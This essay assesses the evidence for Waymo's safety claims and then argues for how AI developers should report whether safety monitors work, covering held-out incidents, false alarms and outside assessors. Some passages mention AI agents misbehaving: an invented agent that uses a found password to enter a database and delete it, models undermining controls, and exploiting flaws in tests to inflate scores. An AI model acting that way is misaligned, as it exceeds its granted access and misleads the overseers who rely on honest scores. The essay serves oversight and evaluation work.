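The researchers timed the software's approach so that the vehicles would collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, the software could have avoided a crash by luck. For example, a driver might have been doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone when another car turned left across the road. Waymo's software keeps to the limit, so from the same starting point it would have reached the junction after the other car had gone. The researchers started the software far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, and then let it drive normally. They ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

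The other driver followed a fixed path whatever the software did, as in a log replay. Scanlon and colleagues consider this a cautious assumption, because real drivers often brake or swerve before a crash. But they also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which the records seldom described. The simulated car could therefore brake hard without being rear-ended, and no passing truck blocked its view. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, and every crash with recorded road conditions had happened on a dry road.

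| Role of the software | Cases | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software's perfect score in the initiator role follows largely from its design. The human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a safe gap. Software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will not repeat those mistakes. It never needed to brake or swerve urgently in these 52 cases.

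The responder cases were harder. The software avoided 32 of the 39 crashes, 20 without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early, and 12 with one. It made four others less severe, all of which involved another vehicle turning left across its path. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 48 to 37 per cent in one of these and from 11 to 0.7 per cent in another. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind. Even if the 39 cases are typical of future ones, the avoidance rate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 66 to 92 per cent.

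Waymo (2021) announced that its software had avoided or mitigated 100 per cent of the crashes, except those in which another vehicle struck the Waymo vehicle from behind. This is accurate, but the exception covers every case in which the software made no difference.

### Why an avoidance rate needs a reference driver

Fatal crashes often involve a driver's failure, which means many other drivers would do well in the same situation. Suppose ordinary drivers get into 1,000 dangerous situations and avoid a crash in 990. If the ten crashes came from momentary lapses, such as a glance at a phone, another ordinary driver put in those ten situations would have a 1 per cent chance of a lapse in each. That driver would avoid 99 per cent of the crashes on average, despite being no better than the drivers who crashed. But if nobody could have escaped the ten situations, even a superb driver would avoid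 none of the crashes.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger. The modeled driver's reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. The driver then brakes, or brakes and swerves, about as hard as people do in real emergencies. Waymo based the model on recordings of human driving, but no real person is so consistently attentive.

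The comparison covered the 16 responder cases in which the software had needed an emergency manoeuvre. The software avoided 12 of these crashes and the model avoided 10. The software cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and the model cut it by 84 per cent, so more than twice as much of that risk remained with the model.

The model only partly represents a human driver, because it drives exactly as Waymo's software does until the danger appears. Its total of 30 avoided crashes therefore includes the 20 that the software avoided by driving cautiously. The software avoided 32 in all. Most of the software's advantage over the original drivers came from caution and attention, and its faster reactions prevented only two more crashes.

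Two crashes are a small margin, but the software also did better in all six crashes that the model failed to avoid, mainly by responding earlier. In three of the six, the model had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. Waymo had given the model a single reaction time for each situation, and a slightly shorter one might have reduced the difference.

One of Waymo's cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a significantly higher speed. If Waymo assumed that the human would approach at the same speed as its car, as the 2022 model does, the comparison can't show whether a careful driver would have passed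 the SUV more slowly.

### The road record to June 2026

Waymo regularly publishes its crash rates alongside a human benchmark. The latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77. That is about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 at the benchmark rate, a reduction of 82 per cent. The 95 per cent interval, which treats the benchmark as exact, is 79 to 85 per cent. By the same calculation, there were three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate, a reduction of 95 per cent (85 to 99).

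The benchmark comes from police records. The company counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there. For example, if human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, and do a tenth of their driving downtown, they average 2.2. If Waymo does half its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 3.

The police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so its figures for those may understate the reduction.

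These choices can change the benchmark greatly. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, calculated 1.27 for the wider urban area in earlier years, without weighting the districts or correcting for unreported crashes. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

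Their overall result is close to Waymo's despite the different benchmark. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, they found that Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its rate for crashes of all severities was 68 per cent below the human rate (ratio 0.32, 95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). In Austin, its rate was 3 per cent above the human one, but Waymo had driven little there.

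To account for unreported crashes, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions that companies had filed and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They thought that a reasonable person would not have called in 78 per cent of cases. The raw totals are therefore a poor guide to safety. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives 797 crashes in six months, but the federal definition of a crash includes any physical contact.

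The injury figures also favour Waymo because its cars often travel empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public if the empty trips don't add traffic, but it doesn't show that the software drives better.

### Where the simulation and the road agree

The simulated results match the road record fairly well by crash type, although their categories differ slightly. The intervals in this table again leave out any uncertainty in the human benchmark.

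| Crash type | Avoided in simulation | Waymo's injury crashes | Human benchmark | Reduction on the road (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 15 | 404 | 96% (94–98) |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 2 | 72 | 97% (90–99.7) |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97) |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94) |
| Front to rear | 2 of 5 | 88 | 169 | 48% (36–58) |

The largest peer-reviewed study of Waymo's record, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, covers 56.7 million miles and found that the greatest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

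The simulated results for front-to-rear crashes, which now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, also matched the road record. In simulation, the software never rear-ended another vehicle, but it could not stop others from rear-ending it. Teoh and colleagues found that on the road, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, although the interval just includes no difference. The simulation left out the traffic behind Waymo's car, but given these results, the omission does not seem to have hidden a serious problem with sudden braking.

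People can still die in these crashes. *Data* (2026), a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a death in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

The simulated and road results match less well for head-on crashes. The software avoided all three in simulation, but on the road Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against a benchmark of 13. Such a small difference could be due to chance. The three simulated successes are also weak evidence, because by the calculation applied to the academic pilot they are compatible with an avoidance rate as low as 37 per cent.

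The road record also can't yet confirm the simulation's result, which was about fatal crashes. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in about 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

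### Failures that past crashes do not contain

A simulation of past human crashes can show which of them the software would avoid, but it can't show any crashes that the software would add. Let a be the share of human crashes that the software avoids, and let n be the number of new crashes it causes, divided by the number of human crashes. Its crash rate relative to human drivers is then

(1 − a) + n,

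and the net reduction is a − n. The simulation measures only a. In the example with 1,000 dangerous situations, suppose the software avoids all ten human crashes but crashes in 20 of the 990 situations that people survived. It would then score 100 per cent in the simulation and crash twice as often as people on the road.

Waymo's road record measures the net reduction in injury crashes, so it rules out flaws serious enough to cancel that reduction in the cities it covers. But crash statistics miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

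Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin documented 19 cases in the autumn of 2025. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Federal investigators opened an inquiry after a media report.

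Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but Waymo's cars did so for an unusual reason. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation to the regulator. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, so it could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way and drive on. No reconstruction of a human crash would have included this fault. The recall covers software that Waymo began releasing in August 2025, more than four years after the simulation. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

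Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the company believed the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, but he gave no figures (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

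The timing of the violations shows that the fix was incomplete, but it may still have made them less frequent. At about 2 million miles a week, Waymo drove some 25 million miles between the faulty release and the update. It drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone. If the update had cut the rate of violations per mile by three quarters, those six months would still have produced about as many violations as the period before it. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met stopped school buses before and after it.

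Flooded roads are another example. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but drove into it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The speed limit was within the range of the 2021 simulation, but the simulation could not have revealed the fault because none of its reconstructed crashes happened on wet roads.

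Scanlon and colleagues had warned that an automated car might fail in ways that people do not, and that people might misread its intentions or drive differently around it. Waymo has other tests for such problems. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes simulations that generate difficult scenes to look for unknown failures. The recalls show that these tests missed some faults, but not how many others the tests caught before release.

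### How far the agreement supports the simulation

Both the simulation and the road record indicate that Waymo's software avoids most of the crashes that human drivers have. The road record only partly supports the simulation, because the simulation tested software from February 2021, which Waymo has updated many times since. Waymo considers every crash it learns of for its collection of test scenarios, so engineers may have tuned later versions on the same 72 crashes. The good road record may therefore be due more to five years of further work than to the abilities that the simulation measured.

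Waymo has also expanded from Chandler, which covers 65 square miles, to several large metropolitan areas with different streets and weather. It also began driving on freeways, which both the 2021 simulation and the human benchmark leave out. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove onto closed freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after the company's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country.

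The outcomes also differ, because the simulation covered fatal crashes and the road record mostly covers injuries. In June 2025, Waymo changed its public data page to focus on injuries and airbag deployments (Waymo, 2025). It argued, reasonably, that these measure safety more directly than minor crashes do, and it still lets people download the figures for minor crashes. But it chose them after seeing years of results. The 2021 study did not forecast a crash rate, so nobody can score it the way OpenAI scored its forecasts of misbehaviour.

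Much of what the simulation got right was easy to predict without it. Anyone could have guessed that a car that obeys traffic lights would have fewer crashes at intersections, and that a car waiting at a light can't avoid being hit from behind. A seriously flawed simulator would probably have produced the same results. A harder test would be to reconstruct Waymo's own road crashes in the simulator, using the software version that was driving at the time, and check whether the simulated car also crashes.

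*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argues that neither simulation nor real driving alone can show that a car is ready, because real driving offers too few miles and simulation is less credible. It also says that predicting how people would react to the car is critical to knowing whether a simulated crash would really have happened.

Most critics accept that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but they doubt how much this proves. According to Infobae, some argue that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with an average human fleet, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data weaken part of this argument. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, in which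 Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, although the drivers of the newest cars still included tired and distracted people.

Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. The school bus violations lend this objection some support, because they do not affect Waymo's crash rate. Teoh and colleagues similarly say that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car safe.

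The IIHS's president, David Harkey, thinks current data collection is too weak to monitor a large expansion. Only Waymo publishes detailed mileage, and it does so voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues therefore could not calculate crash rates for its competitors. They also had to sort 1,692 overlapping federal records into 977 separate incidents and read the descriptions themselves, which they say will be impractical as the fleets grow.

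## How such evidence should be reported

Outside researchers could recalculate Waymo's crash rates because the company has to report its crashes and chooses to publish its mileage. AI developers seldom publish enough for anyone to check a claim about a safety measure this way. They could fit most of the missing information on one page without releasing any logs, but no current AI standard requires all of it.

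### What a reader needs

Eight pieces of information would be enough to judge most claims that a safety measure works:

| What to report | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Which cases the developer used for tuning | Whether a success was to be expected |
| What it fixed before seeing outcomes, and when | Whether it could have fitted the scoring to the result |
| How many variants it tried | How much of the best score may be luck |
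| Counts, with intervals | How far the rate could differ on new cases |
| False alarms at the same threshold | Whether staff could work with the measure |
| What the replay or simulation left out | Which steps between a flag and less harm remain untested |
| Who ran the test and chose the cases | Who could have influenced the result |
| What live result would count against the claim | Whether the claim predicts anything |

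A developer has to report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. If it quoted the detection rate at a lenient threshold and the false-alarm rate at a strict one, it would be claiming a combination that the detector can't achieve at any single threshold.

A variant should count as tried once anyone has seen its score on the test cases, even if the engineers then dropped it. Otherwise a company that tested 20 wordings could sincerely report that it had tested one monitor.

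Developers most often leave out the last item in the table. Future incidents could disprove the claim that a monitor will flag at least seven of the next ten, but not the claim that it "would have helped."

### Setting the rules before seeing the results

Medicine has the best evidence that preregistration changes what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care also improved over the period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

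A developer testing a monitor on past incidents can't preregister the test before they happen, but it can freeze the monitor and scoring rules before running the monitor on the held-out incidents. If the monitor's instructions are secret, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. The code doesn't reveal the instructions, but anyone who later sees the file can recompute the code and confirm that the file hasn't changed. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of 20 variants and reveal only the best one, so developers should also have to say how many variants they have registered and what each is for.

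Blinding means that the people who decide what counts as a failure don't know what the monitor flagged. Suppose a monitor flags eight of 12 clear incidents and three of six borderline ones. Reviewers who can see the flags may count the three flagged borderline cases as incidents and dismiss the other three. The detection rate would then be 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent. If they instead counted the three unflagged borderline cases and dismissed the flagged ones, it would be eight out of 15, or 53 per cent.

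OpenAI used both rules for its forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour, and its dated record let readers see what it corrected later.

### What standards for AI require

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers following it report how they built and graded the test, how they got the model's best performance, how uncertain the results are and what results would have changed their conclusion. These details are also relevant to tests of safety measures. But STREAM is about what a model can do, so it doesn't cover which past failures shaped a filter or how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

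The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers safety measures. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its chapter on safety and security requires evaluations with internal validity, meaning the result is correct for the test setting, and external validity, meaning the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside that setting. Developers must also consider whether a measure works as planned, whether someone could get around it and whether it may weaken over time. They must report at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only the best ones.

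The code sets these goals but leaves it to developers to show that they have met them. A company could comply without stating how many variants it tried or how often its monitor raises false alarms. The full report also goes to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most.

REFORMS (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024), a 32-question checklist for research that uses machine learning, deals most directly with tuning. Researchers have to explain how they chose their final model and why no information from the test data could have leaked into its training. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier found such leaks affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. A company could use these questions for a monitor almost unchanged. But the checklist was written for scientific papers, and it does not cover whether staff would respond to an alert or whether an attacker could adapt.

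OpenAI, the company that replayed its own incidents, recommends in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that reports state the claim, the exact system tested, the budget for time and attempts, and the checks for anything that could distort the score. One of the playbook's examples shows how much such checks can change a result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

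For tests of safeguards, the playbook calls for reporting which configuration the testers attacked, how they attacked it and with what budget. It doesn't mention false alarms or past incidents used for tuning. In a footnote, OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misaligned behaviour, which its monitors are supposed to catch.

### Why medicine separates accuracy from use

Medical researchers use different reporting rules at different stages of research. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies that build a prediction model or measure its accuracy, often on existing patient records. Its 27 items include which data the researchers used for development and which for evaluation, why the sample was large enough, whether the people judging outcomes were blinded, and how uncertain the results are. DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022)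 covers the first small trials in which doctors use an AI system with real patients. Researchers following it report how often doctors followed the system's advice, what errors and harms occurred, and what the researchers changed during the trial.

A prediction model's measured accuracy may not hold in another hospital. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays. They found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, whereas the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The program missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

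An accurate system can also fail for reasons that do not appear in any set of records. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses in Thai clinics use Google's program for detecting eye disease. The program rejected 21 per cent of the photographs as too poor to grade, partly because the clinics could not always darken the room. Researchers need a small live trial to find such problems before a large one exposes many more patients to them.

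A developer could test a monitor in similar stages, first on held-out incidents, then on live traffic with no one acting on its alerts, then with a few teams and their reviewers, and finally by comparing teams with and without it. OpenAI's incident replays belong to the first stage. Monitoring differs most from medicine in that a developer may replace its model every few months and opponents may study the monitor to evade it. Results from any stage therefore go out of date much sooner, and the developer should name the model and monitor version they apply to.

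### "Our monitor would have caught the incident," rewritten

Suppose the invented company wants to say this about the agent that entered a database with a password it had found and deleted the database half an hour later. With invented numbers, a full statement might read:

> On replay, our monitor raised an alert 30 minutes before the agent deleted the database. We had tuned the monitor on this incident, so we expected it to succeed. Of the ten incidents we know of from the past year, we picked six at random for tuning and tried 14 versions of the monitor on them. On March 1 we froze the final version and ran it once on the other four. It flagged three (75 per cent; 95 per cent interval 19 to 99). At the same threshold it flagged 60 of 5,000 harmless sessions (1.2 per cent; interval 0.9 to 1.5), or about 24 false alerts a day at our current volume. All ten incidents were deletions or misused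 passwords. We can't tell from a replay whether a reviewer would have acted or what the agent would have tried next. Reviewers stopped the agent within 30 minutes in four of five unannounced drills. Our own staff ran every test, and nobody outside the company has checked the logs. We think there is about an 80 per cent chance that the monitor catches more than half of incidents like these. We will publish its record on the next ten. If it flags four or fewer, or raises more than 40 false alerts a day, we will withdraw this claim.

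The 80 per cent comes from the same kind of Bayesian calculation as the one for the academic pilot. It uses only the four held-out incidents and leaves out the six tuning incidents, including the one that the original sentence was about.

The company chose its withdrawal rule so that an effective monitor would seldom trigger it by chance. A monitor that catches 75 per cent of incidents has about a 2 per cent chance of flagging four or fewer out of ten, while one that catches 30 per cent has an 85 per cent chance. But at ten incidents a year, the test will take about a year, and the company will count only the misses that somebody discovers.

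The statement includes the drills because only about one alert in 1,200 would be real. Reviewers succeeded in four out of five drills, which suggests that they can act in time when they take an alert seriously, but they may be slower after months of false alerts.

A press release has no room for all this, but it could use a sentence that is only a little longer than the original claim and much harder to misread: "A monitor we tuned on this incident flagged it 30 minutes early and caught three of four incidents we had kept aside for testing."

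### What developers can reasonably keep back

Developers have good reasons to withhold their logs and their monitors' instructions. Logs can contain users' private conversations, working passwords and details of weaknesses in other companies' systems. If a developer published its monitor's instructions, attackers could look for gaps in them, and later models might learn the instructions from their training data.

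But outsiders then have to take the company's word about selection and tuning. They can't tell whether it left out an eleventh incident that the monitor missed, or whether its engineers had already looked at the four incidents it describes as held out. The numbers in the invented statement reveal almost nothing sensitive, but someone still has to check them against the logs.

Developers that have let outsiders see confidential material have usually had a say over what those outsiders publish. METR (2026) opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports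 outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A note like METR's lets readers take the company's influence into account, though it doesn't remove that influence.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups whose staff would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. One of their four questions is whether a model's reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the existing monitors may have missed. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality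 and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than an assessment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, sees the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

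Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that refusal.

The right to describe what is missing lets Apollo tell readers when it reached a conclusion but had to remove the evidence. This right helps less with records that the assessors never see. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so a reassuring result may not apply to other periods.

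Critics mostly object that the access is too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, said the company had overpromised in September and wanted to retreat from its promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that in an independent investigation the company would not have the final say over much of what assessors can investigate. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI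 Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Broad access matters most for finding incidents that nobody has reported, because an assessor can't request a record without knowing that it exists. To check a claim about a replay, an assessor would need only the complete list of known incidents, the monitor's version history and the scores of the versions engineers discarded. None of the announced assessments includes such a check of OpenAI's incident replays. METR had proposed studying internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, but OpenAI settled on a narrower scope. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle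 on a later assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which could include the replays.

### Audits under the White House Accord

OpenAI presents the four assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In this one-page agreement of September 29, 2026, six companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The agreement is voluntary and carries no penalties. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord does not name the auditors or set detailed technical standards for what they must test.

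The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check against exist. Those standards will also apply to the companies' controls, not to the audits. As of early December, an auditor could approve a monitor based on a single replayed incident without breaking any rule of the Accord.

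Parts of an audit standard exist. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for the conditions in which evaluators operate. OpenAI has also published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and that the claim should name the conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. The claim "our monitor would have caught the incident" is incomplete because it names none of these. The principles also give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish. This is sensible for a security hole, but the report should then describe the measure both before and after the fix, so that readers don't see only the repaired version.

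### What strict rules would cost

Strict reporting rules need not slow developers down, because they only restrict what a developer may claim while it collects more evidence. The invented company can run the monitor from the first day and call the evidence preliminary. It would need a year to collect its next ten incidents, by which time it might have replaced both the agent and the monitor. If it waited for that result before switching the monitor on, the agent could do damage that even a mediocre monitor would have prevented.

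A more serious drawback is that companies might disclose less. OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. That is too little time to run a blinded test with held-out cases. A company that publishes its false-alarm rate and its misses also looks worse than a competitor that publishes neither, and disclosure can carry legal risk. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

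The best reply is to keep incident reports separate from claims about safety measures. Within six days, a company can report what its agent did, and it needs no detection rate to do so. It needs the eight items only if it also claims that a new safeguard would have stopped the agent, and it can leave out that claim until it has the evidence. The amount of evidence required could also depend on how the claim will be used. A blog post might need only the tuning cases and the counts, but a decision to release a more dangerous model because a monitor will contain it should require all eight items and someone from outside to check them.

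Aviation's reporting rules suggest a way to reduce the legal risk. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar arrangement for AI companies could protect prompt reports of near misses without having to protect misleading claims about safeguards.

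Reporting rules can also fail because people ignore them. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 medical studies that used machine learning against the original TRIPOD guideline, published in 2015. The median study reported 39 per cent of the items that applied to it. A voluntary standard for safety measures would probably be followed no better, so regulators, auditors or customers would have to refuse claims that lack the required information.
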